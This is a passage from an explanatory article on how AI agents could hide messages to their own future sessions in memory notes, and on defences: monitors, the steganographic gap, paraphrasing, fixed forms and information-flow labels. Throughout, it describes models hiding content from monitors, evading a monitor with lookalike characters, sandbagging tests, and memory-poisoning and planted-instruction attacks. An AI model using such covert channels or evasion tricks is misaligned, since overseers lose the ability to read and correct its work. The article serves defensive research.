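The proof also assumes that the monitor lacks the key, which is doubtful when an agent writes to itself. The session that writes a note and the session that reads it have the same weights, but a company that runs the model on its own computers has them too. The second session recovers hidden content by processing the note and its other inputs with those weights. A monitor with the same weights and inputs could do the same computation, so strictly speaking the sessions have no key that it lacks, and the theorem does not prove that it must fail.

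The monitor may still fail in practice. If the model has learnt a private convention in training, the convention is in the weights, but nobody can read it directly from billions of numbers. The monitor could ask another copy of the model what the note means, but a copy inclined to hide the convention may give an innocent explanation.

The sessions could share a secret if they both see something the monitor doesn't. Suppose the company shows the monitor only the notes, to protect its clients' privacy, while both sessions load the same customer file. An account number in the file could then serve as a key. So could text on a web page that both sessions can open, if the company doesn't log what they read. To rule out such keys, the company has to give the monitor every input the sessions receive.

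An outside receiver may have a secret that the company never sees in readable form. For example, someone who tampered with the model's training could have taught it a code, which the company would hold only in the weights. Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2026 that two parties can sometimes hide their communication without agreeing on a secret beforehand.

### What does an innocent note look like?

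In the example with two phrases, the monitor knew that honest agents write "requested" 70% of the time. Companies rarely have such statistics about their agents' notes. Collecting innocent examples to estimate them is circular, because the monitor must already be able to tell which examples are innocent. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the reasoning that models write before they answer.

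The company could compare new notes with its archive, but the agent may have been hiding content in its notes since the first night. Notes by another model would differ in style for harmless reasons, since normal writing varies a great deal between models and training methods. The distribution of normal notes also changes with the day's work. After a bad quarter, for example, more clients will ask for more time, and more notes will record those requests.

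Rerunning the session many times and using the resulting notes as a reference does not help a monitor detect hidden content. If the model has learnt to hide content, it will also do so in the reruns, so the suspicious note will look normal beside them.

Without a reference, monitors tend to judge whether a text looks odd. This test can flag harmless text and miss hidden content that looks ordinary. Anwar and colleagues give an example of strange wording in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which could be a code or a harmless by-product of training.

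### A detector that has no results yet

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (August 2026) proposes a detector for agents that belong to different organisations. The monitor has access to their messages, tool calls and timing, but not their models. The detector combines five kinds of evidence, mainly the mutual information between what agents write and what happens afterwards.

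An agent that reviews research proposals may open with a strength or a weakness. Both are common and either may be true, so a monitor can't detect a code from a single review. If the opening repeatedly predicts which proposal a group of agents will favour, the agents may be using a code. Checking for this pattern could catch messages that an agent sends by choosing which true facts to mention, which a test of word frequencies would miss. It could also raise false alarms, because an honest review should influence the outcome too.

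The detector sets its alarm threshold using control runs without collusion. An experimenter can create these by giving the agents no reason to collude, but a company can't be sure that its own agents aren't colluding, so it still has to find a reliable reference.

The planned experiments cover auctions, peer review and code review, in populations of 4, 8 or 16 agents. In the runs with collusion, a quarter or half of the agents collude, typically hiding a message of one to three bits per round. In some conditions, they spread a message over three or five sessions. The colluding agents know how the detector works and can revise their code up to eight times. The detector may wrongly flag 1% or 0.1% of cases.

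The paper has tables of detection rates for these conditions, but it labels every number an "illustrative placeholder", to be replaced once the experiments have been run. It therefore provides no evidence of how well the detector works. It also gives no measurements to support its claim that current methods largely miss messages spread across sessions.

The claim is plausible for a monitor that starts fresh each session, as the example with a hundred notes suggests. The paper's proposed remedy is to link each agent's records and test them together. A company that controls the store can easily do this because it has all the notes.

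The paper also predicts that detection will become feasible when agents send more than about one bit per round. A note can hold far more hidden data than an auction bid. In the earlier example, an agent that kept to the honest word frequencies could send up to 286 bits a night before becoming statistically detectable. Anwar and colleagues cite 2023 work by Schroeder de Witt and others on practical ways to hide data without changing the distribution of the text.

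### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar and colleagues do without a reference by comparing how much two equally capable readers benefit from a text. The Receiver knows the code, and the Sentinel, which the monitor trusts, does not. If there is a hidden message, the Receiver should benefit more than the Sentinel from the text.

The monitor chooses a task with known answers and a way to score it. Let U(X) be the best average score a reader can get from the task's ordinary inputs X, and let U(X, Z) be the best average score with the suspicious text Z as well. The information that the reader can use is

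I = U(X, Z) − U(X).

The steganographic gap is I for the Receiver minus I for the Sentinel. Dividing it by the Receiver's I gives the normalised gap:

1 − I(Sentinel) / I(Receiver).

Suppose the company tests whether the next night's session and the Sentinel can tell from the nightly note, without the customer file, which clients will default. Without the note, each is right 50% of the time. With it, the session is right 95% of the time and the Sentinel 60%. The note improves the session's accuracy by 45 percentage points and the Sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 35 points and the normalised gap is 0.78. A single hidden bit produces this large gap because the measure depends on the message's usefulness rather than its length.

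The gap can therefore expose a hidden message even when the text carrying it is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary text. Anwar and colleagues prove that if the task is to tell ordinary texts from those with hidden messages, and the Receiver always succeeds, the normalised gap is 1 − TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of text. The gap therefore grows as the distributions become more alike.

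### What the experiments found

In their first experiment, Anwar and colleagues gave the Receiver a model's readable reasoning and gave the Sentinel the same text with a varying share of the words in a simple letter-shifting cipher. The normalised gap rose from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were. This shows that the measure responds as it should, but the Receiver did not have to decode anything.

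They then trained small models to keep track of a series of coin flips. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When the model with four code words was the Receiver and a model with no code words was the Sentinel, the normalised gap was 0.92. The gap fell to 0.29 when the Sentinel knew two of the four words. It was also smaller when an ordinary Sentinel had more time to reason, because the Sentinel could then often work out the code.

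In another test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it inserted a backdoor into a program, and measured which models could recover the input that activates the backdoor. The gap grew with training and was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5. One possible reason is that related models share habits that help them decode each other's text.

Ciphers and odd code words would make most human readers suspicious. The experiments on loan applications are more relevant to a company's notes. A model learnt to reveal an applicant's nationality in a summary through one of six features, such as writing "employment" instead of "job", or presenting the same facts favourably or unfavourably. The correct decision depended on nationality, and the applicant's finances alone gave the right answer only about 70% of the time. The Receiver was right every time, while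 a Sentinel trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries was right in 48% to 74% of cases. The gap was between 27 and 52 percentage points, so the measure detected all six codes. (The same summaries also served to test whether paraphrasing removes hidden content.)

One of the largest gaps was partly an error. In the code that used capital or lower-case headings, the Sentinel was right only 48% of the time because the summaries were so unlike its training examples. When the Sentinel first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65% and the gap fell from 52 to about 35 points.

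In a separate experiment, a model learnt to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. The original model, without this training, served as the Sentinel and predicted the loan decision with the same 88% accuracy as the trained model. There was no positive gap, because any capable model could pick up the tone. Anwar and colleagues do not count this as steganography. But a human monitor who missed the slant would still miss information that the next reader used.

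### Why a gap of zero does not clear the agent

The Sentinel has to be as capable as the Receiver but unable to decode the hidden message, and such a reader is hard to find when an agent writes to itself. If the company uses another copy of the same model, both readers can decode any code the model has learnt, so the gap between them is zero even if a message gets through. If it uses a weaker model, the Receiver may do better only because it is better at reading ordinary text. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels, or using human readers if the aim is to find out what people cannot detect.

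The measure also depends on the task. In one experiment, the cipher changed words but left numbers unchanged. The gap was close to zero when readers had to solve a mathematics problem, because they could get the answer from the numbers. It was large when they had to tell whether the text mentioned being under evaluation.

Anwar and colleagues prove two general limits, using a message encrypted with a key that only the Receiver has. The first is that the test can miss a message if it leaves out information needed to decode it. Suppose the agent reports whether a client will default, but reverses the answer if a reference number in the customer file is odd. If the company leaves that number out of the test, even the Receiver can't use the message, so the gap is zero. In real use, the next session sees the number and recovers the answer.

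The second limit is that no finite set of tasks can catch every hidden message, because some message will produce a gap only on a task outside the set. Such a message must be useless for every task in the set, so each added task narrows what the agent can hide. A company can therefore get real protection against the disclosures and actions it fears most by testing for them.

Timing is a particular problem for memory because the measure detects a message only if it affects the Receiver's performance during the test, and a note can stay in the store for months before a later session uses it. The agent may also deliberately do badly in the test. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder here than in an ordinary evaluation, because the agent has to do about as well as a Sentinel whose ability it may not know.

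### Which agents does reading catch?

The table sets out how far a monitor can get with different agents, assuming that it reads everything in the store.

| What the agent does | Can the monitor catch it? | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its plan in plain language | Yes | Someone who acts on what they read |
| Uses a cipher or strange code words | Usually, even without decoding them | A rule that rejects text nobody can explain |
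| Uses ordinary words in unusual proportions | Yes, given enough notes | A reliable sample of honest notes |
| Matches honest notes and helps the next session with a task the company tests | Not from the text alone, but the steganographic gap may reveal it | An equally capable reader without the code |
| Matches honest notes and has an effect only later, or only with information missing from the test | There is no general way to show that it can | – |

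The last row includes an agent that hides a message in its choice of which true facts to report. If it makes that choice as an honest agent would, the monitor will find nothing suspicious in any single note. A company that has read a year of notes and found nothing has good evidence against plain messages and clumsy codes, but much less against an agent that hides messages in normal-looking notes, because it would expect to find nothing in those notes either.

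## Can rewriting stored entries remove hidden content, and what does it cost?

A monitor who can't tell an honest note from one with a hidden message can rewrite both. Replacing the agent's wording while keeping the meaning destroys any code in the wording. Rewriting does much less against an agent that hides a message in which true facts it reports. The methods that restrict this choice also leave the next session with less information.

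### Why rewriting needs no detection

In the earlier example, the agent could hide 3 bits by choosing among eight ways of saying that a client wants more time. Suppose the company's software replaces all eight with "Client requests extension." The next session then reads the same sentence whichever wording the agent picked, so the 3 bits are lost. The software doesn't need to know the code or judge whether the note looks suspicious, so this works even if the agent's notes match the statistics of honest ones.

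The general rule behind this is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let W be the hidden message, E the entry that the agent writes and R the rewritten entry. If R depends on W only through E, then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; E).

Rewriting can destroy information about the hidden message but can't add any. If the rewriter can produce only K different outputs, there is a second limit:

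I(W; R) ≤ H(R) ≤ log2 K.

The counting bound also applies to the set of notes the rewriter can produce. If the rewriter turns each note into one of 512 forms, at most 9 bits per note get through, even if the agent has billions of acceptable notes to choose from.

The company has to keep the original entry away from the receiver, including any copy in a log or search index. It also has to consider what else the rewriter reads. Suppose W is whether a client will default. If the rewriter reads the customer file as well as the agent's note, its output could reveal W even if the note did not. R would then depend on W through the file, and only the limit of log2 K would still hold.

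Even perfect rewriting leaves the agent free to decide what to report. An agent that picks three of ten open tasks to mention can still send 6.9 bits.

### How much detail does the reader need?

A rewriter must know which details matter to the legitimate reader. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) introduced the term minimal requisite fidelity for a level of detail that is acceptable to users but low enough to destroy covert messages, in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. They built an active warden for a network firewall, meaning one that alters the messages passing through it rather than only watching them. Los Alamos National Laboratory says such wardens preserve the open communication while stopping "extraneous or ambiguous information".

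Internet traffic suits this approach because a specification gives each field of a packet a definite meaning. The warden can work out which details the recipient needs, so it can eliminate certain channels completely. Images have no such specification, so a warden can add only as much noise as viewers will tolerate. The nightly note's file format and field order can follow exact rules, but its sentences cannot, so the company can expect firmer guarantees for the structure than for the prose.

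A warden that has to rely on noise may need less of it than expected. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found that when no secret key protects a hidden message, the number of errors needed to ruin it grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text or image that carries it. Ruining a message in a carrier four times as long therefore takes at most about twice as many errors, and spreading a message over more material makes it less robust.

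### Normalising characters and word choices

The mildest kind of rewriting changes nothing that a human reader would notice. A normaliser replaces lookalike characters with one standard character, deletes invisible characters, evens out the spacing and sorts the fields of structured data. Without it, an agent could send a bit by choosing between the Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о". Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model learned by itself to replace banned characters with lookalikes to get past a monitor during training. To use a normaliser, the company has to trust only a short program that always gives the same output for the same input.

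Fixed rules can also standardise some wording, for instance by replacing every "requested" with "asked for", but they work only for the word choices they list.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) combines such rules in a monitor for an agent's outgoing messages. Metere's own company, Enclawed, produced the work and ran the tests. The monitor's text methods could apply equally to stored notes.

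The monitor has ten stages for text. The first normalises characters, spacing and field order. Three more check for passwords and other sensitive data, random-looking blocks, and repeated messages with only cosmetic changes. Another three rewrite the text. One removes patterns in spaces and punctuation, one standardises synonyms, contractions and active or passive sentences, and one uses a language model to rephrase the whole message. A deployment runs at most one of the last two. The remaining three stages add random delays, limit the rate and volume of messages, and can send filler messages to disguise the timing of real ones.

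Metere tested the monitor with fifteen programs that hide random bits in text, images or sound, each with a matching decoder. He measured the residual capacity as the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits, corrected for the upward bias of small samples. The residual capacity fell to zero for fourteen of the programs. The other program hides bits in the average brightness of an image. The monitor can't make brightness uniform without ruining the image, so it allows eight levels, which limits the channel to 3 bits per image.

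The monitor reduced the capacity of the text channels to zero only when every stage enforced its rules. The default setting reduced it by 60.2% on average. That setting flagged every message with content hidden in spaces, punctuation, synonyms or blocks of encoded data, but let all of that content through.

A measured residual capacity of zero also does not prove that the rewritten text contains no hidden information. The decoder works from that text, so by the data-processing inequality its output can contain less information about the hidden bits than the text does, but not more. A better decoder might recover something that the tested one missed. In addition, the programs that hid bits in wording used the same kinds of choice that the synonym stage standardises, and none used the choice of which facts to report.

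### Paraphrasing by a second model

A second language model can rewrite whole sentences without a list of rules. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) made an early estimate of how much hidden content survives this kind of rewriting. They hid random messages in answers by GPT-4 and other models of the time, using methods such as an invented acronym or a choice among 16 opening sentences, and then had the weaker GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers. Almost always, fewer than 2 hidden bits per answer survived, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text.

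At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 500-word note of about 3 kilobytes would carry 9 bits, the same as the form's limit. But that limit applies to every possible code, while the rate is an average for the methods Roger and Greenblatt tried on models that are now long outdated.

The average can also hide occasional large leaks. Some of the messages were 30 bits long. Under Roger and Greenblatt's formula, a 30-bit message that survives intact 8% of the time, and is otherwise completely lost, counts as 2 bits. If the nights were independent, an agent that repeated this message every night for 30 nights would have a 92% chance of getting it through at least once.

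Choosing a paraphraser is difficult because it must be too weak to recognise and preserve a hidden message but strong enough to preserve the text's meaning. Roger and Greenblatt give examples of content that a weaker model might be unable to change safely, such as a large prime number in an encryption program or the order of two commands in code. On one set of general questions, paraphrased answers scored 8% lower. On mathematics questions, the loss was very small compared with the difference in ability between the two models. At 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5 added about 5% to the cost and 50% to the delay.

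The agent's text may also contain instructions to the paraphraser. Metere's monitor prompts its rephrasing model to treat the message purely as data, but he acknowledges that this does not guarantee protection against a capable attack. If the model is unavailable, his monitor sends the message without rephrasing it. A company that protects a memory store should save a standard entry instead, because an agent could otherwise get its own wording through by making the paraphraser fail.

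### What survived in the loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on the loan summaries in which a model had learnt to reveal an applicant's nationality. They divide codes into structural ones, which hide information in formatting; syntactic ones, which hide it in wording; and semantic ones, which hide it in meaning. They trained the model on two codes of each type and tested each code on 1,000 summaries.

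They used two prompts to have a model paraphrase the summaries. In the mild prompt, they told the model to keep every detail and standardise the style. In the harsh prompt, they told it to disrupt anything that could carry a code, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while keeping the meaning. The table gives the share of loan decisions that the receiver then got right. The receiver could get only about 70% right from the finances alone.

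| What carried the code | Type | Original | Mild paraphrase | Harsh paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | Structural | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | Structural | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Syntactic | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Syntactic | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | Semantic | 100% | 100% | 95% |
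| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | Semantic | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only the code that relied on choosing between active and passive sentences. Even the choice between "employment" and "job" mostly survived, which casts doubt on Metere's claim that rephrasing by a model discards all of an attacker's choices of wording. His tests did not include the rephrasing stage.

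The harsh paraphraser disrupted all four codes in formatting and wording, but some of the drop in accuracy came from damage to the summaries. The steganographic gap accounts for this damage, which affects both readers. After harsh paraphrasing, the gap was still 13 percentage points for headings and 8 for lists.

Neither paraphraser removed the semantic codes, and a better one might not either, because a paraphrase that preserves the meaning also preserves a code in the meaning. The company could catch the invented risk categories by checking each summary against the application. The favourable and unfavourable readings would be harder to catch. One summary might present a degree as a sign of earning potential and another as overqualification, and a fact-checker can't easily reject either.

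### The damage that paraphrasing did

A model compared the versions of 100 sampled summaries per code and found that harsh paraphrasing had damaged 12% to 24% of them, depending on the code. Mild paraphrasing damaged about 3% overall. The harsh paraphraser turned "$11,457" into "more than $11,000" and "12 years" into "a decade and a half". In one case it changed annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones.

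These errors also affected decisions when there was no code to remove. Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 ordinary summaries with the harsh prompt and gave them to a model trained on ordinary summaries. The model rejected 59% of the applications it should have rejected, down from 67%, and accepted 74% of those it should have accepted, up from 71%. The paraphraser had blurred or dropped details such as high expenses, which made the model more lenient. A company that rewrites its agent's notes could introduce a similar bias without noticing.

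The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against an ordinary agent. Anwar and colleagues planted the codes by training the model on examples. A code that emerges by itself might be noisier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room for interpretation than mathematical solutions do. On the other hand, an agent might combine several codes.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a paraphraser to make hidden content readable instead of removing it. It rewrote the coin-flip models' text so that a reader who didn't know their code words could use it too, without changing the answers of the reader who did. This almost eliminated the steganographic gap. The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the information was already in the text and the paraphraser only made it easier to use. A company could use this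 method to expose a code to its monitor, but it would need a task on which the hidden content affects performance.

Paraphrasing is also an unreliable test of whether a model hides reasoning in its wording. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic paraphrased reasoning from the trained model, then trained one copy of its base model on the reasoning as written and another on the paraphrases. If the second copy does worse, the wording may have contained hidden reasoning, or the paraphraser may have damaged the visible content. If both do equally well, there may have been no hidden reasoning, or it may have survived paraphrasing.

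### Can an agent learn to get past the rewriter?

If a rewriter removes one code, an agent may switch to another that survives. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes covert channels in networks that automatically adjust to get around filters. A language model could adjust in a similar way if a paraphraser rewrites its text throughout training, because training may reward any code that survives the rewriting and improves the model's results, which would teach the model to use it.

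*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training the model without a paraphraser and adding one only at deployment. If performance doesn't fall when the paraphraser is added, this is some evidence that the model doesn't depend on a code in its wording. Developers who need a paraphraser during training could switch to a very different one afterwards, in the hope that codes adapted to the first would fail against the second.

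An early test, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), paraphrased models' reasoning and found no sign that hidden content contributed much to their accuracy. Newer models are harder to assess. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), rewording can moderately reduce the performance of models not trained for it, even when they use no hidden code, for example by removing hedges such as "perhaps". The system card for Claude Mythos suggests that current models can cope with some paraphrasing after extra training. The same work describes an extreme case in which a small model learns to turn any string of bits into sentences that keep their message after paraphrasing. A paraphraser that worked on one model may therefore not work on the next.

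### Summaries and fixed forms

A summary by a second model removes most of the agent's wording and some of its content, so a message hidden in a minor detail may disappear. But an agent can often predict what a summariser will keep. For example, it can make the summary more likely to include the Smith account by mentioning that account first and calling it urgent. A word limit still leaves K large, because even 50 words allow an enormous number of different summaries.

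The company gets more protection if the summariser works from the session's log instead of the agent's note, because the agent then no longer selects the facts. The agent can still influence the summary through the order in which it does its work. The company also has to trust the summariser with all the data, to judge what matters, and not to hide content of its own.

A fixed form leaves the least room for hidden content. It comes close to Lampson's masking, in which the caller determines everything the confined program outputs. With the 9-bit form, the company determines everything except which of the 512 possible versions the agent submits. If the company's software can fill in a field from the company's own records, it masks that field completely.

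Metere notes that an agent can always leak one bit by deciding whether to send a message. A nightly store can close this channel by having the software write an entry every night, whatever the agent does. If the agent submits nothing valid, the software should store one of the 512 ordinary forms, because a blank entry or an error message would be a 513th possibility that the agent could choose.

| Method | What it removes | What survives | Whom the company must trust |
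|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising | Lookalike and invisible characters, spacing, field order | Wording not covered by a rule, and all choices of meaning | A short program |
| Paraphrasing | Some or most codes in formatting and wording | Exact names and numbers, tone, choice of facts | A second model |
| Summarising the note | Most wording and minor details | The facts that the agent gets the summariser to keep | A second model that also judges what matters |
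| Fixed form | Everything except the listed options | The choice among the options, true or not | A short program that checks the form |

### What an agent loses without its own notes

Some tasks require an agent to remember a decision it has not told anyone. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) uses the game as an example. The agent must think of a word, keep it secret and answer the player's guesses consistently. In an ordinary chat, the software discards the model's private reasoning after each turn, so the model sees only the public conversation when it answers the next guess.

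They prove that an agent restricted in this way can't keep a fixed secret. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The correct answer is yes for "cat" and no for "car". The agent sees the same conversation in both cases, so it has the same chance of saying yes and can't be certain of answering correctly in both. It can avoid the problem by revealing the word, but then the word is no longer secret. It could still make up answers that fit some word, but it would be choosing the word as it went along.

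To test this, they stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several separate copies. In one copy they asked the agent for its word, and in the others they asked whether it was thinking of each of five words that fitted the clues. The agent passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed in the first copy and rejected the others. They ran the same kind of test with an agent playing a patient with a hidden illness, which a medical student might use to practise diagnosis. Each result in the table comes from four models, with 50 runs per model and task.

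| What the agent could keep between turns | Hangman, runs passed | Hidden illness, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Four existing systems that store and retrieve memories | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| A private note that the agent could rewrite when it chose | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note that it rewrote at a fixed step every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |
| All its private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |

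The existing memory systems did badly because they mainly extract and organise what is already in the conversation. A company that replaces its agent's notes with summaries of what the agent visibly did could have the same problem. A log of tool calls and e-mails might not contain a plan that the agent had made but not yet acted on, so the agent would have to plan again in the next session and might choose a different plan. The company can reduce this risk by including the agent's reasoning in the log, but this again gives the agent free text in which to hide information.

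The experiment suggests that useful notes can be short, though it covers turns of one conversation rather than nightly sessions and doesn't compare free notes with forms. The private notes typically had fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of the space the full reasoning took up. At the assumed 0.5 hidden bits per token, 100 tokens could carry 50 bits, compared with 325 for the 500-word note. The company could lower its note limit to 100 tokens and check whether the agent still does its job.

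The notes in these tasks need to be hidden only from the player, so the monitor can still read every entry. The tasks do limit what a paraphraser can change. If it replaced the secret word with a synonym, the agent would give inconsistent answers for the rest of the game. But if the word is left alone, an agent that can choose any of 4,096 words can send 12 bits through its choice. The company can close this channel without spoiling the game by having its own software draw the word at random and write it in the note. This also works for random file names or encryption keys, but not for a plan, because the company needs the agent's judgement to make one.

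## What does information-flow control guarantee when an agent keeps memory?

Information-flow control limits where an agent's note can go without changing the note, whereas rewriting limits what the agent can hide in it. The company's software labels each piece of data and lets it move only where the label permits. The software doesn't check the wording, so the agent gains no advantage from using a clever code.

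Strict labelling keeps a secret out of every store that outsiders can read. But within a few sessions almost everything the agent remembers is labelled confidential, and systems that relax the rule to keep the agent useful reopen small channels. Labels also do little against hidden state, because a plan the model makes up itself does not come from labelled data.

### The strictest label wins

Dorothy Denning set out the standard scheme in 1976. It has a set of labels and an order between them, where A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. If the only labels are public and confidential, then public ⊑ confidential. Any two labels have a join, written A ⊔ B, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Labels ordered this way form a lattice.

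If a program computes a result from inputs labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the result gets the label

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

A summary of a public document and a confidential one is therefore confidential, even if every sentence in it comes from the public document.

A label can also list the people who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines such lists by keeping only the people who appear on all of them. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a note based on both.

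Other labels record whether data can be trusted. A result based on both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and the software can refuse to let it trigger a payment. Most information-flow systems for agents use labels mainly to stop instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or e-mail.

Labelling a language model's output is difficult because the model processes its whole context as one stream of tokens, and nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced a given sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls it an open challenge to decide which parts of the context to label separately. It also suggests labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. Without a reliable estimate, the safe choice is to give everything the model writes the strictest label in its context.

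### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the guarantee that strict labelling aims at, noninterference, in 1982. Changing the secret inputs must change nothing that an observer with low clearance can see. Let h be the secret inputs, l the public inputs, and O(h, l) everything the observer sees. The system satisfies noninterference if

O(h, l) = O(h′, l) for all h, h′ and l.

An agent picks its words partly at random, so O(h, l) is the probability distribution of what the observer sees. If that distribution is the same for every secret, the observations carry zero bits about the secret. This guarantee is stronger than zero capacity, because the channel that slowed down with each use had zero capacity and still delivered short messages.

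Suppose the company keeps a public store and a confidential store, and its software discards any write to the public store by a session that has read confidential data. Now suppose the agent's whole history runs twice, with the same public inputs and random choices but different customer files. Until a session reads confidential data, it receives the same inputs in both runs and so behaves the same way, including in whether it opens the customer file. After reading the file, it may behave differently in the two runs, but the software discards its writes to the public store in both. The public store therefore has the same contents in both runs.

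This argument makes no assumption about how the agent writes, so it rules out codes based on synonyms, tone or the choice of which facts to report, as well as codes that nobody has thought of, even if the message is only one bit long. Paraphrasing doesn't give this guarantee, since the codes in the tone of the loan summaries survived it.

The argument assumes that the rule covers everything readers of the public store can observe. The company has to give each store its own quota, because a shared one would let a confidential session signal through the quota error. It also has to start public sessions at fixed times, or a confidential session could signal by varying how long it runs.

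### Three nights with labels

The rule becomes costly when sessions read each other's notes. In the table, each session loads the note from the night before.

| Night | New data | Who may read the new data | Who may read that night's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Smith's file | Ana, Ben, Carla | Ana, Ben, Carla |
| Tuesday | Jones's file | Ben, Carla, Dev | Ben, Carla |
| Wednesday | Public web pages | Everyone | Ben, Carla |

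On Wednesday, the agent is asked to write a help page for the company's website. It never opens a customer file, but it loads Tuesday's note, so the software lets only Ben and Carla read the page. The same restriction applies to the output of every later session that loads the latest note, so the store becomes useless for public work.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that labels of this kind can tighten only a finite number of times before they settle. This guarantee helps little here, because the labels could settle with nobody on the list. The paper also proves that if a label is too strict for an action, reading more data never helps.

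*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory attack of the same name, includes a policy that works this way with trust labels. A session becomes tainted once it retrieves a tainted memory entry or uses a tool that brings in untrusted content, and entries keep their labels permanently. The paper proves that, under this policy, no series of malicious e-mails can make a session send data out after it has retrieved a tainted entry.

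In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how useful an agent remains under this policy. They scored seven capabilities and took the harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The policy scored zero with every model and every kind of memory in their main comparison. They were testing a rival to their own system, but the result is what we would expect from the three-night example. They also recorded a 10% attack success rate for the policy with one model, GLM-5, under two kinds of memory, so the software they tested may not exactly match the proof.

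### Labels that disappear

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps labels for one run and then erases them, according to *MemLineage* (2026). If the agent saved a note during that run, the next session receives the text without its label. *MemLineage* instead attaches the label to the memory entry, so that it survives from session to session. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes leakage between sessions as the default when an agent's memory has no mandatory labels.

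The software also has to set the label when the agent writes the entry, without relying on what the entry contains. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page containing an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever anyone mentions backups. The agent summarises the page in its own words, so the note looks like its own harmless memory. Weeks later, a user asks about backups and the agent sends the list.

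Louck modelled this on a small scale, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and used a program to check every reachable state. The attack succeeded when the software assessed entries by their content, but failed in all 3,270 reachable states when each entry inherited the label of its sources. The result depends on the software having an accurate record of where each piece of data came from.

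### Separate stores

The simplest way to stop labels from piling up is to keep notes in separate stores. The company creates one store for each client and one for public work, and its software loads only the store that the night's job requires. Wednesday's session then loads only public notes, so it can publish its help page.

The agent can no longer carry lessons from confidential work into public work. While working on Smith's file, for example, it might discover that a spreadsheet tool corrupts dates. It can't record this in the public store, even though the fact has nothing to do with Smith, because the wording of the note could hide information about Smith.

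### Keeping data away from the planner

FIDES avoids raising the label by keeping restricted data out of the context of the planner, the model that decides which tools to call. When a tool returns data whose label is stricter than the context's, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass this name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when it makes the call. This lets the planner forward an e-mail to a colleague without reading it.

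If the planner needs information from the contents, it can query a second model that has no tools. The software stores the answer in a new variable with the same restrictions. If the planner opens this variable, the label of the planner's context rises. But FIDES also records the answer's type, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would block free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with instructions planted in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With label checks, none succeeded against either. The table shows the share of tasks each planner completed when there was no attack.

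| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks on average across the four settings. The ordinary planner completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. FIDES's advantage over the ordinary planner with checks roughly doubled with o1, which reasons at more length.

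These results concern planted instructions more than secrets. In the tests, FIDES hid data only if it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, and it did not restrict the second model's answers to fixed types.

Costa and colleagues do not claim noninterference either. They prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which rules out copying secret data directly to a public place but does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. For example, an agent that has read Smith's file could fetch the day's headlines from a public website if Smith will default, and fetch nothing otherwise. The request contains no data from the file, but the website's operator learns whether Smith will default. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool call with public effects after the agent has read a secret.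 That prohibition protected the public store in the argument with two histories.

### Labels that last from one request to the next

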